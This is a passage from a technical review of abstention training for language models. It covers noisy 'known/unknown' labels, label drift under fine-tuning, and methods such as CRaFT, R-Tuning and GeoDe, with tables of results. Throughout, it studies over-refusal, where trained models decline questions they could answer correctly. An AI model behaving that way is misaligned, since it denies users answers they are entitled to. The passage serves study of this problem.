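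The labels in *Know2Guess* avoid this problem because they were fixed when the test was built and don't depend on any model's answers. Of its 1,200 questions, 960 have an answer and 240 have none, such as "Which artist created the mural 'Northern Survey' for the Alderport civic hall in 2006?" The set includes 120 questions kept for development. These labels have no sampling error, and fine-tuning a model can't make them out of date. But they don't show which of the answerable questions a given model can answer. Even Qwen3.5-9B, the best of the nine models tested, got only 48% of the answerable test questions right, so "should answer" would be a poor knowledge label for about half of them. The style of the unanswerable questions also makes them easy to recognize. A simple classifier that used only words and letter sequences ranked an unanswerable question above an answerable one about 98%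 of the time, so a model could do well at refusing them without assessing its own knowledge.

Offering an option to abstain can also change the measurement. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* gave three commercial models 1,000 true-or-false logic problems, with and without "Unknown" as a third option. With the option, the models abstained on 34.5% of the problems and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Replacing "Unknown" with a random word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect. Repeating the question would not have exposed the problem on 66% of the affected items, because the models abstained in all three further attempts.

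Without the "Unknown" option, the models got about 66% of the abstained items right. The paper concludes that they could answer these problems, but coin-flipping would have scored 50%, and models that could solve about a third of the items and guessed the rest would also score 66%. At that accuracy, answering would still have been better than abstaining on average with $c=1$, but not with $c=3$, which requires 75%. The effect almost disappeared on multiple-choice questions and was weaker in larger models. The affected problems test logic rather than memory, so they show only that a labelling prompt with an "Unknown" option could hide knowledge, not how much factual knowledge it would hide.

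Labels taken without documents can be wrong for a system that searches for documents and adds them to the prompt, as many deployed systems do. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025), Zhou, Huang and colleagues first sorted questions by whether Qwen-2.5-7B could answer them unaided, then added ten documents. When all ten were irrelevant, the model refused 35.5% of the questions it should have answered, compared with none when it had no documents. After R-Tuning, the rate was 10.5% without documents and 67.8% with irrelevant ones. When one of the ten documents was helpful, the share of the original model's answers that were right rose from 41% to 86%, so many questions labelled "should refuse" had become answerable. Zhou and colleagues kept the old labels so that they could compare the settings, and they therefore advise caution in reading the refusal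 scores. A developer whose system will retrieve documents should take the labels with documents in the prompt.

Changes in wording may matter less. Calderon and colleagues asked thirteen models about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, in wording close to the source and in more natural wording. None of their 104 statistical tests showed a significant difference. But they compared overall distributions of results, so a change in wording could still make some questions easier and others harder without changing those distributions.

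### Facts that sampling does not bring out

Sometimes a model's internal activations point to an answer that it never gives. *Inside-Out* drew 1,000 replies from each of three models to each of about 1,700 questions. It also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations, to judge whether a proposed answer was correct. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 replies were wrong. But for 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once. That share fell to 7.2% under a stricter test, which also required the model to give the right answer a probability below 1%.

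One question asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma-2-9B gives "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.012. The probe ranks both "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above every wrong answer. A label based on ten replies to this question would almost certainly be "unknown".

That label is correct, since the model will usually answer "BMW", but a different way of using the model may bring out the hidden fact. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as stored if a model can usually supply it after reading the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it, and as known if the model usually answers all four questions about it correctly. By these standards, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro store 95–98% of the facts but fail to recall 26–34% when they answer without reasoning first, and 11–12% when they reason. Labels taken without reasoning will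 therefore understate what a model can answer when it reasons. These figures are not rates of mislabelling, though, because requiring success on all four questions is stricter than an ordinary knowledge label. Fine-tuning may also bring out hidden facts, which would be a case of drift.

The failures are more common for facts from less visited Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro stored 99.5% of facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. Without reasoning, it could recall 84.6% of the stored facts in the first group but only 63.3% in the second. Questions that reverse the order of the original text were also harder. For example, a model may correctly answer where Oasis played its first concert but fail to name the band when given the venue.

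A developer could avoid using sampled answers to label questions. *Teaching Large Language Models to Express Knowledge Boundary from Their Own Signals* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's internal confidence to decide which questions it knows. This removes the need for a grader, but a question would be labelled "known" if the model were confident of a wrong answer.

### One error rate for each class, or one for each question

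Many methods for learning from noisy labels assume class-conditional noise, in which every member of a class has the same chance of a wrong label. For example, each known question might have a 20% chance of being mislabeled, and each unknown question a 5% chance. Under instance-dependent noise, the chance varies from one question to another. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) defines a special case, boundary-consistent noise, in which errors are most common where the right label is most uncertain.

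Knowledge labels fit the instance-dependent description much better. With $c=1$, the questions at 0.1 and 0.4 are both unknown, but under the "at least five" rule their error rates differ by a factor of more than 200. If a dataset contained equal numbers of each, the average error rate for the class would be about 18%, which is half the true rate for the questions at 0.4 and about a hundred times the rate for those at 0.1. Grading errors also vary with the type of answer, as the figures for manufacturers and record labels show, and recall failures vary with the popularity of the fact.

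Sampling error under the "at least five" rule is roughly boundary-consistent, and *Purging the Gray Zone* likewise finds mixed labels near the boundary that a probe draws between known and unknown. Grading errors can also occur far from the boundary. For example, a model may be certain that DuBridge was a physicist, but the question is labeled "unknown" because the grader rejects the answer over a word ending. A class-conditional noise model might still be a tolerable approximation if nearly all success probabilities were close to zero or one and the grader failed equally often on every kind of question.

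Error rates that vary between questions can be harmless. Menon and colleagues prove that if every question's error rate is below one half, the classifier that best predicts the noisy labels is also the best at predicting the right ones, given enough data and a flexible enough classifier, because the right label remains the more likely one for every question. The "at least five" rule meets this condition except for questions just below the threshold. With $c=1$, the "any" rule breaks it for every question with a success probability between about 0.07 and 0.5. In that range, more training questions would only teach the model more reliably to answer when it should refuse.

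The result also depends on choosing whichever label is more likely. Suppose a cautious developer wants the model to answer only if the probability that the question is known exceeds some higher level $t$. If a fraction $f(x)$ of the labels for questions like $x$ are flipped, the cut-off on the noisy labels has to be

$$t+f(x)(1-2t).$$

For $t=0.75$, this is 0.70 where 10% of labels are wrong and 0.65 where 20% are. The developer would need to know the error rate for each kind of question, and can't work it out from the noisy labels alone.

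*Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) shows that, in the general case, no method can guarantee an error below a level proportional to the average noise rate without some clean labels or strong assumptions about the data. For sampling error, a developer can have both, because the binomial formula describes how the noise arises, and a few hundred more replies to a subset of questions give nearly clean labels. Neither helps with errors caused by the grader or the prompt. To find those, the developer has to check some replies by hand, as *Inside-Out* did, and relabel some questions with the prompt that users will get.

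## Labels that fine-tuning makes out of date

Even if careful sampling and grading produce a label that fits the original checkpoint, the label becomes out of date when fine-tuning moves the question's success probability across $c/(1+c)$. Average accuracy is a poor measure of how often this happens, because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers to each question before and after a further stage of training. Across almost 30 combinations of model and training stage, it counts the questions that went from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, changed answers in both directions. The models lost a low to moderate share of their right answers, most heavily in culture and general knowledge,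 and made substantial gains in mathematics.

Some of these changes are only luck. If two models guess independently between two options, 25% of the questions will go from right to wrong and another 25% from wrong to right, although neither model knows anything. For questions with $k$ options, Harmon and colleagues estimate the share that guessing alone would turn from right to wrong as

$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}}),$$

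where $a_{\text{pre}}$ and $a_{\text{post}}$ are the accuracies before and after training, and subtract it from the observed share. Anyone who samples a model twice to look for stale labels needs a similar correction.

### Movement in both directions

The clearest breakdown by how well a model knew each fact is an older one. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested Google's PaLM 2-S on short questions built from Wikidata facts. They put each question to the model with ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples. For each prompt they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples. This gave four categories, and they then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of them and tested it on other questions. The last two columns of the table give accuracy when they stopped training at its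 best point, and after 50 passes over the data:

| Category | Before fine-tuning | Share of questions | Trained on the natural mixture | Trained only on "Unknown" facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Most probable answer always right | 24% | 98.0%, then 95.5% | 95.6%, then 55.8% |
| MaybeKnown | Most probable answer sometimes right | 23% | 67.6%, then 61.7% | 52.9%, then 36.6% |
| WeaklyKnown | Only random samples ever right | 17% | 14.1%, then 14.8% | 6.5%, then 12.2% |
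| Unknown | Never right | 36% | 1.8%, then 2.5% | 0.6%, then 3.2% |

On WeaklyKnown questions, the model's most probable answer was never right before fine-tuning and was right about 14% of the time after it. Long training on unknown facts also made the model lose more than 40% of its correct answers to HighlyKnown questions.

Under the natural mixture, the gains on WeaklyKnown and Unknown questions are small, amounting to about 3% of all questions if the test set has the same mix of categories as the whole dataset. Zhang and colleagues' LLaMA model gained far more on ParaRel, about 26 points. PaLM 2-S may have gained less because the worked examples had already made the format clear, leaving less for it to learn from fine-tuning. A developer can probably keep some labels from going out of date by using a labelling prompt that makes the format clear.

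### Where the new right answers come from

A model can start answering a question correctly because it has learned the fact or because it has become better at producing a fact it already stored. Gekhman and colleagues found that better production matters more, at least early in training. When their model did best on new questions, it had learned most of the known training facts but few of the unknown ones. Training on MaybeKnown facts rather than HighlyKnown ones raised accuracy on other MaybeKnown questions from 60.1% to 69.9%. The training data didn't contain the answers to those questions, so the model must have stored them already. Harmon and colleagues say that gains after training often reflect better elicitation.

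Abstention training should shift the balance further towards elicitation, because a refusal target leaves out the reference answer and the model can't learn the fact from it. The main form of R-Tuning is an exception because it keeps the reference answer. Another exception occurs when a lucky guess gets a question labelled "known". Training then teaches the model the answer, so a label that was wrong at first may become right.

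### Why known facts get lost

Gekhman and colleagues fitted a straight line to test accuracy during training, using the shares of the training set that consisted of known and unknown facts the model had already learned:

$$\text{accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here accuracy is in percent, $|D|$ is the size of the training set, and each $N$ counts the facts learned so far. Learning known facts raised accuracy on new questions, and learning unknown facts lowered it by about as much. The same pattern held for types of question that weren't in the training set, with smaller effects of 3.2 and −3.0. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was learning a habit of answering without grounds.

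Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues give a different explanation in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew well and 8,000 it didn't know, and tested it on other facts it knew well. Accuracy on the test facts reached 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the new facts. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy ended at 95.8%.

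To find the cause, they taught the model made-up places. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Learning 10,000 new facts with realistic names lowered the model's score on real places by 10.3 points, compared with 2.1 for identifiers. With a million facts of each kind, the drops were 39 points and at most 4. If the cause were a habit of answering without grounds, or a shortage of storage space, both kinds of name should have done similar damage. The experiment shows that resemblance between new and old facts matters a great deal, but it covers only the relation between places and countries, so it doesn't rule out a contribution from habit elsewhere.

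Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory, in which each subject $x$ has an internal representation $k_x$, called a key, and each answer $y$ has an output direction $u_y$. One training step on a new subject $x_j$ with answer $a_j$ changes the score of answer $y$ for an old subject $x_h$ by

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\;u_{a_j}-\bar u_j\rangle\cdot\langle k_{x_j},k_{x_h}\rangle,$$

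where $\eta$ is the size of the step and $\bar u_j$ is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. The first product measures how strongly the step favours answer $y$, and the second how much the two subjects overlap. Training on "Bergadena is in Greece" therefore raises the score of "Greece" for Milan too. Once enough such steps have lifted "Greece" above "Italy", the model gets Milan wrong, and a "known" label for that question has gone stale.

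Kaplan and colleagues also found two ways to limit the loss of old facts. Updating only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, kept accuracy on old facts at 93.1%, but the model learned almost none of the new facts. Self-distillation, which adds a penalty to keep the model's output probabilities close to those of an earlier checkpoint, cut the drop in accuracy on old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned nearly all the new facts. Either method should keep "known" labels valid for longer, although the study tested answers rather than refusals.

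Abstention training may already avoid part of this loss, because its refusal targets contain no new facts. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to the unknown half of a training set with "I don't know". The trained model answered 58.7% of the test questions at its best point and 55.6% after 50 passes, and 61.8% of its answers were right both times. Right answers therefore fell from about 36.3% to 34.4% of all questions. When the reference answers were left in place, they fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. Refusal targets roughly halved the loss over long training, but the model gave fewer right answers at both points.

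### How refusals spread to similar questions

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe how learning one example changes a model's responses to others. Suppose that a training step teaches response $y_u$ to question $x_u$. To a first approximation, the log-probabilities of the responses to another question $x_o$ change by

$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x_o)\approx-\eta\,\mathcal A(x_o)\,\mathcal K(x_o,x_u)\,\mathcal G(x_u,y_u).$$

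$\mathcal G$ is the gap between the model's current prediction and the target, and $\mathcal K$ measures how much a weight change that affects one question also affects the other. $\mathcal A$ converts changes in the model's raw scores into changes in log-probability. For example, training a model on a handwritten 4 also makes it more likely to read a similar-looking 9 as a 4. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the same influence may lead a language model to answer one question with phrases or facts from the response to another.

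Ordinary training gives each question its own response, so these influences push the model toward many different responses. In abstention training, thousands of questions share the response "I don't know", and their influences add up. By this reasoning, a known question that closely resembles many unknown ones could be refused even if its label was right and the model could still answer it. Correcting stale labels would then remove only some of the over-refusal.

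### Losing the ability to abstain

Fine-tuning can also make a model stop abstaining on questions whose "unknown" labels are still correct. In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) took two chat models that already admitted ignorance about unfamiliar subjects, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and fine-tuned each on three sets of new facts. Two sets were fictitious, and one came from news after the models' training data ended. They then asked questions the models had no way of answering. For example, before fine-tuning, Llama said that it wasn't aware of Kevin Farrell announcing anyone's death on April 21, 2025. (Farrell announced the death of Pope Francis.) After full fine-tuning on unrelated facts, it replied "The death of a 14-year-old boy."

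Human judges found no appropriate abstentions after full fine-tuning in any of the six combinations of model and dataset. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and keeps the original ones fixed, preserved abstention on at most 15% of questions, and R-Tuning on at most 19%. Experience replay, which mixes other data into the training, preserved it on 49–81%.

The method that Shen and colleagues propose, SEAT, reached 95–100%. It freezes a random selection of the weights. It also makes a copy of each training example with the subject replaced by an invented one, and adds a penalty when the new model's output on the copy differs from the original model's:

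$$\mathcal L_{\text{SEAT}}=\mathcal L_{\text{FT}}+\gamma\,\mathcal L_{\text{KL}}$$

$\mathcal L_{\text{FT}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, $\mathcal L_{\text{KL}}$ measures the difference between the two outputs, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The model learns the new fact about the real subject while its response to a near neighbour stays the same. SEAT models also recalled the new facts almost perfectly, so they weren't refusing everything. But the abstention scores cover only questions the model should refuse, so they don't measure whether it wrongly refuses questions about older facts.

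*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, August 2026) reports that it matters a lot whether the answers in the training data match what the model knows. The experiment used long answers, each containing many claims. In its method, Recall Rewrite, a stronger model writes five questions about each factual claim, and the base model answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two of the questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. The stronger model then removes the unknown claims, or writes a refusal if too little is left.

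In one test they varied the share of known claims in the training answers, while keeping the number of answers (1,777) and refusals (302) the same. They then asked each model for biographies of 500 people. The model refused 214 of the requests when all the claims in its training answers were known, 13 when half were known, and 4 when none were. The training answers also got shorter, from an average of 16.5 claims to 12.6, which may have affected the number of refusals. Even so, this is direct evidence that false "known" labels can undo refusal training, because they lead to training the model to state facts it can't recall.

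Recall Rewrite greatly reduces coverage. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same prompts, it raised the share of supported claims in the biographies from 36.0% to 56.2%, but refusals rose from 4 to 252 and the number of supported claims fell by about half. The model also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing. Becker and colleagues took their labels from the base model and kept them fixed, so the method doesn't address drift.

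Later training sometimes makes refusals more common. The public checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open seven-billion-parameter model, refused the biography requests 9 times after supervised fine-tuning, 200 times after preference training and 229 times after reinforcement learning. A developer therefore can't assume whether the next stage of training will make refusals more or less common.

### CRaFT's diagnosis: similar questions with opposite labels

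CRaFT (Certainty Represented Knowledge Flow for Refusal-Aware Instructions Tuning), which Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2024, is the best-known attempt to deal with out-of-date labels before abstention training begins. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) used it to train Llama, Qwen and Gemma models to say when they don't know. They then trained the models to refuse dangerous requests, in that order because the reverse substantially reduced the models' general ability and the number of correct answers they gave.

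CRaFT addresses both of the problems that Zhu and colleagues identify in the standard recipe, which they call Cor-RAIT. To measure static conflict, in which similar questions carry opposite labels, they take the model's last-layer representation $r$ of each question. For every "unknown" question, they find the most similar "known" one and check whether the cosine similarity of the two exceeds a cut-off $\tau$. The share of "unknown" questions that pass is the Conflict Rate for Similar Samples:

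$$\text{CRSS}=\frac{\text{number of } i\in U \text{ with } s_i>\tau}{|U|},\qquad s_i=\max_{j\in K}\,\cos(r_i,r_j)$$

Here $U$ is the set of "unknown" questions and $K$ is the set of "known" ones. Under Cor-RAIT, the rate was substantial even at a cut-off of 0.97. Because the formula uses the closest match in the whole "known" set, the rate tends to rise as that set grows, so a fair comparison requires "known" sets of similar size.

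They address this by selecting questions by certainty as well as correctness. For multiple-choice questions, certainty is the negative entropy of the option probabilities. For open questions, it is the average similarity between ten sampled replies, measured by a separate model that turns sentences into vectors. This selection clearly lowered the CRSS.

The theory behind it is weaker. Zhu and colleagues argue that a tiny change in the representation can make the probability of the right answer jump, while certainty changes smoothly. But their derivation computes that probability with a softmax function, which is also smooth, so only the top-ranked answer can change abruptly. A simpler explanation for the lower CRSS is that the method takes "known" questions from those the model is most certain about and "unknown" ones from those it is least certain about, and leaves out the middle, where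 the two kinds mix.

### Rehearsing the training to see which questions move

To predict staleness, or dynamic conflict, CRaFT runs a small rehearsal. It fine-tunes a copy of the original model on about 1,000 questions that the model already answers almost perfectly. The idea is that such examples add no new facts and show how fine-tuning changes the model's use of the facts it has. CRaFT then measures every question again and computes

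$$\Delta\mu=\tilde\mu-\mu_0,$$

where $\mu_0$ is the question's correctness before the rehearsal and $\tilde\mu$ its correctness afterwards. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, correctness is the probability that the model gives to the right option. On TriviaQA, it is the share of ten sampled replies that are right.

Zhu and colleagues give counts for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct after a rehearsal on 1,000 questions. The figures for questions at or above 0.5 follow from their totals:

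| | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Questions below 0.5 before the rehearsal | 5,175 | 42,457 |
| Of these, higher afterwards | 3,571 (69%) | 5,034 (12%) |
| Questions at or above 0.5 before the rehearsal | 8,867 | 45,165 |
| Of these, higher afterwards | 1,169 (13%) | 4,154 (9%) |

The 69% is their main evidence that dynamic conflict is common, but a rise doesn't necessarily cross 0.5, and the counts don't show how many questions did.

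In the MMLU figures, low probabilities mostly rose and high ones mostly didn't. This would also happen if the model had only become less sure of all its answers and could answer no more questions than before.

On TriviaQA, chance is a more serious problem. Suppose a question's success probability is 0.2 both before and after the rehearsal. With ten replies each time, the second count of correct replies will exceed the first in about 39% of cases. Some of the 5,034 rises must therefore be noise, and we can't tell how many without a repeat measurement of the unchanged model. The number of rises also grew with the size of the rehearsal, to 9,553, or 22.5% of the low-scoring questions, when 8,000 training questions were used instead of 1,000.

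The rehearsal also differs from the training it stands in for. It contains only answers, whereas the real run has four refusals for every answer. It uses 1,000 examples, compared with 5,000 for MMLU and 10,000 for TriviaQA in the real run. For LLaMA3 on TriviaQA, its maximum learning rate was one-eighth of the real run's. The rehearsal trains only on well-known facts, and Kaplan and colleagues found almost no forgetting under that condition, so it may miss forgetting that the real run causes.

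### The selection rule

With these measurements, CRaFT builds its training set as follows:

1. Questions with $\mu_0$ at or above a threshold become candidates for "known".
2. Questions below the threshold become candidates for "unknown" only if $\Delta\mu<0$. CRaFT discards the others, on the grounds that the model is on its way to answering them.
3. From the "known" candidates, it keeps those with the highest certainty and leaves their answers unchanged.
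4. From the "unknown" candidates, it keeps those with the lowest certainty and replaces their answers with "I don't know".

The original model then trains on the result in the usual way. CRaFT also computes the change in certainty, but the rule never uses it.

With a threshold of 0.5, a question that rises from 0.3 to 0.4 drops out, although "unknown" is the right label both before and after the rehearsal. Throwing out a good label does little harm when there are plenty of others. But taken literally, the second step would also discard every TriviaQA question that the model never got right, because a score of zero out of ten can't fall and so $\Delta\mu$ can't be negative. Those questions have the safest "unknown" labels. Elsewhere Zhu and colleagues say that CRaFT excludes questions with $\Delta\mu>0$, which would keep the ones that stay at zero, and this is probably what they intended.

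### Does CRaFT reduce over-refusal?

Zhu and colleagues tested CRaFT on two models and four datasets, and report that it alleviates over-refusal. They also tested a version with the drift filter but without the certainty ranking. Each cell gives the percentages of right and wrong answers, followed by the Truthful Helpfulness Score (THS):

| Model and test | Cor-RAIT | Drift filter only | CRaFT |
|---|---|---|---|
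| LLaMA2-7B, MMLU | 44.5 / 39.6 / 11.3 | 38.4 / 32.1 / 11.5 | 43.9 / 36.4 / 12.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B, ARC-Challenge | 55.8 / 38.1 / 11.1 | 52.5 / 32.9 / 13.9 | 54.7 / 35.9 / 12.6 |
| LLaMA2-7B, TriviaQA | 41.3 / 18.3 / 19.7 | 38.5 / 15.7 / 20.1 | 38.5 / 12.9 / 23.3 |
| LLaMA2-7B, Natural Questions | 16.2 / 27.6 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 22.1 / 5.4 | 15.8 / 22.4 / 6.5 |
| LLaMA3-8B, MMLU | 63.9 / 21.6 / 20.4 | 62.1 / 18.4 / 25.0 | 53.3 / 9.6 / 34.0 |
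| LLaMA3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 79.4 / 16.2 / 12.2 | 78.2 / 17.3 / 6.5 | 74.1 / 12.7 / 21.4 |
| LLaMA3-8B, TriviaQA | 45.4 / 13.2 / 18.8 | 43.0 / 11.2 / 20.5 | 43.5 / 10.9 / 21.5 |
| LLaMA3-8B, Natural Questions | 17.2 / 25.6 / −0.1 | 15.8 / 23.5 / −0.1 | 19.0 / 27.5 / 0.4 |

CRaFT has a higher THS than Cor-RAIT in every row. The largest gain is for LLaMA3-8B on MMLU, from 20.4 to 34.0, but right answers also fall from 63.9% to 53.3%, while wrong answers fall from 21.6% to 9.6% and refusals rise from 14.5% to 37.1%. These results don't show that CRaFT fixes over-refusal, since in seven of the eight rows it gives fewer right answers than Cor-RAIT and refuses more. The exception is LLaMA3-8B on Natural Questions, where right and wrong answers both increase by almost two points.

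The extra refusals can still be worthwhile. On MMLU, LLaMA3-8B lost 10.6 points of right answers and 12.0 points of wrong ones, which raises the score if $c$ is above about 0.88. With $c=1$, the score rises only from 42.3 to 43.7. The gain in THS looks much larger because THS there penalizes a wrong answer about twice as much as it rewards a right one. For LLaMA2-7B, the extra refusals raise the score on all four tests once $c$ exceeds about 0.5. For LLaMA3-8B on ARC-Challenge, $c$ must exceed 1.5. So CRaFT usually makes a better trade between errors and refusals than Cor-RAIT does, usually by refusing more.

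The drift filter deals with stale labels, and the middle column shows its effect. It raises THS in six rows, leaves it unchanged in one and lowers it in one, but the number of right answers falls in all eight. If "unknown" labels on improving questions were the main cause of over-refusal, the number of right answers should have risen, since the filter removes exactly those labels.

The make-up of the training set may explain this. Zhu and colleagues kept four refusals for each answer in every version, so the filter changed which questions had refusal targets but didn't reduce their share. With a cleaner set of refusals, the model may have learned to refuse more readily. A training set of 5,000 with that ratio also needs 4,000 questions with refusal targets, but with a threshold of 0.5, at most 1,604 of the low-scoring MMLU questions would have survived the filter for LLaMA3-8B. Either the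 threshold was higher or the training set contained fewer different questions. A higher threshold would have put questions that the model usually gets right among the refusals.

The filter does worse in one row, LLaMA3-8B on ARC-Challenge, where THS drops from 12.2 to 6.5. On the 1,172 test questions, the filtered model gave about 14 fewer right answers and 13 more wrong ones, so it is worse whatever the value of $c$. The difference is smaller than the drop in THS makes it look, because THS penalizes wrong answers heavily on this test.

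Adding the filter to the certainty ranking gave a somewhat better result. Full CRaFT had a higher THS than certainty ranking alone in six rows, including all four for LLaMA3-8B, where it gained 6.2 to 8.7 points. Right answers again fell in those six rows. THS fell only for LLaMA2-7B on the two multiple-choice tests, where right answers rose by 4.2 and 3.3 points.

Certainty ranking alone did more to reduce refusals on open questions. Compared with Cor-RAIT, it raised the rate of right answers by 3.7 to 5.1 points on TriviaQA and Natural Questions for both models. It also raised the rate of wrong answers, by as much as 16 points for LLaMA3-8B on Natural Questions, which lowered that model's THS on both tests.

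The results also vary with the number of rehearsal questions. For LLaMA3-8B on MMLU, THS was 27.7 with 200 questions, 28.4 with 500, 34.0 with 1,000 and 31.2 with 1,629. On ARC-Challenge it ranged from 13.8 to 21.4. All of these scores beat Cor-RAIT, but the main results use 1,000 questions, the best number for both tests. On TriviaQA, the number hardly affected LLaMA2-7B's scores.

CRaFT does not correct "known" labels that go out of date. A question whose score falls from 0.6 to 0.4 in the rehearsal remains a candidate for "known", because the rule checks $\Delta\mu$ only for questions that start below the threshold. Ranking by certainty gives some protection, since the top-ranked questions tend to lie far from the threshold. But on MMLU, 87% of the questions that started at or above 0.5 did not rise, and Becker and colleagues found that training a model to state facts it can't recall almost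 eliminated its refusals. Checking $\Delta\mu$ for these questions too would need no further measurements, but it would still be a single forecast made before the real training starts. *KARL* describes the same limitation in GRAIT, CRaFT's successor, which weights examples by their gradients but keeps the labels fixed.

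## Keeping only the labels least likely to be wrong

TriviaQA has 87,622 training questions, and CRaFT trained on only 10,000 of them. A developer can therefore drop the questions with doubtful labels and still have enough to train on. CRaFT drops questions if the model's answers to them improve during a rehearsal training run. Other methods use the model's replies, activations, gradients or training loss to find labels that may be wrong.

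The simplest filter is R-Tuning-01, a stricter form of R-Tuning. It samples ten answers to each question and keeps the question only if all ten are right or all ten are wrong. With $c=1$, a question with a success probability of 0.4 should be labeled "unknown". The "at least five" rule mislabels it 37% of the time. R-Tuning-01 keeps it with the wrong label only about once in 10,000 times and removes it in more than 99% of cases. But R-Tuning-01 also removes about 65% of the questions with success probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, which the "at least five" rule almost always labels correctly.

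Requiring ten matching results does nothing about errors that repeat, such as those of a grader that rejects "physicist" for Lee DuBridge every time.

### Distance from a probe's boundary

GeoDe (Geometric Denoising), the method proposed in *Purging the Gray Zone*, looks for doubt in the model's activations. It works as follows:

1. The original model answers 10,000 TriviaQA questions, and a grader marks each answer right or wrong.
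2. For each question, GeoDe takes the activations $x$ in the model's last layer at the final token of the question, before the model has written anything. It fits a linear probe that predicts from them whether the answer was right, with probability $\sigma(w^\top x+b)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function.
3. For each of the remaining 77,622 questions, it computes the distance from the probe's boundary, $d(x)=(w^\top x+b)/\lVert w\rVert$. A positive value predicts "known", a negative one "unknown", and a larger distance means more confidence.
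4. It keeps the 25% of questions farthest from the boundary, about 19,400.
5. Questions with positive $d$ keep their reference answers, and those with negative $d$ get "I don't know". The original model then trains on the result.

Because the probe's prediction sets the target in the last step, GeoDe relabels questions as well as filtering them. Suppose the grader would reject "physicist", but the activations for the DuBridge question look like those for other scientists the model knows. The probe can then label the question "known". It can also label a question "unknown" when the model guessed the right answer by luck. GeoDe also reduces the amount of grading, since the developer needs graded answers only for the first 10,000 questions.

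Probe-Tuning, one of the methods tested against GeoDe, also takes its labels from a probe but doesn't filter by distance. Comparing it with R-Tuning shows the effect of relabelling, and comparing it with GeoDe shows the effect of the filter. The table gives $F1_{rel}$ out of 100 after training on TriviaQA:

| Model and test | R-Tuning | Probe-Tuning | GeoDe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, TriviaQA | 74.4 | 75.7 | 77.1 |
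| Llama3-8B, Natural Questions | 58.7 | 62.5 | 64.0 |
| Llama3-8B, SciQ | 63.5 | 64.5 | 68.3 |
| Llama3-8B, SimpleQA | 25.4 | 22.6 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 75.0 | 73.3 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, Natural Questions | 58.7 | 59.4 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, SciQ | 59.3 | 58.5 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, SimpleQA | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

SciQ contains school science questions, and SimpleQA contains short factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4. Relabelling alone helped in four of the eight rows, hurt in three and made no difference in one. Adding the filter helped in all eight, although by less than a point for Qwen3-8B on SimpleQA. The benefit extends to questions from other sources and is larger for Llama than for Qwen. On Alcuna, a set of questions about invented entities, Qwen3-8B refused 94.5% of the questions after GeoDe and 78.2% after R-Tuning. Llama refused about 98% after either method.

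### How much of the gain comes from cleaner labels?

If GeoDe works by removing wrong labels, questions close to the boundary should make worse training data than questions far from it. *Purging the Gray Zone* tests this with Qwen3-8B:

| Training questions | $F1_{rel}$, TriviaQA | $F1_{rel}$, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Farthest quarter (GeoDe) | 77.6 | 61.6 |
| Middle quarter | 74.6 | 58.4 |
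| Nearest quarter | 73.2 | 58.0 |
| Ten matching results (R-Tuning-01) | 76.2 | 60.0 |
| Unfiltered (R-Tuning) | 75.0 | 58.7 |

The order is as expected, but the differences are small. Among the tenth of questions nearest the boundary, the probe ranks a known question above an unknown one less than 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Many of the labels in the nearest quarter must therefore be close to random, yet training on them lowered the TriviaQA score by only 1.8 points compared with R-Tuning. Errors near the threshold do the least harm when a model answers or refuses, and the same may be true of label errors in training.

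The three quarters are equal in size, so the amount of data can't explain the differences between them. The mix of known and unknown questions might, but the paper doesn't give it for each quarter. In a separate test with 20,000 training questions, a higher share of "known" questions raised the rates of both right and wrong answers.

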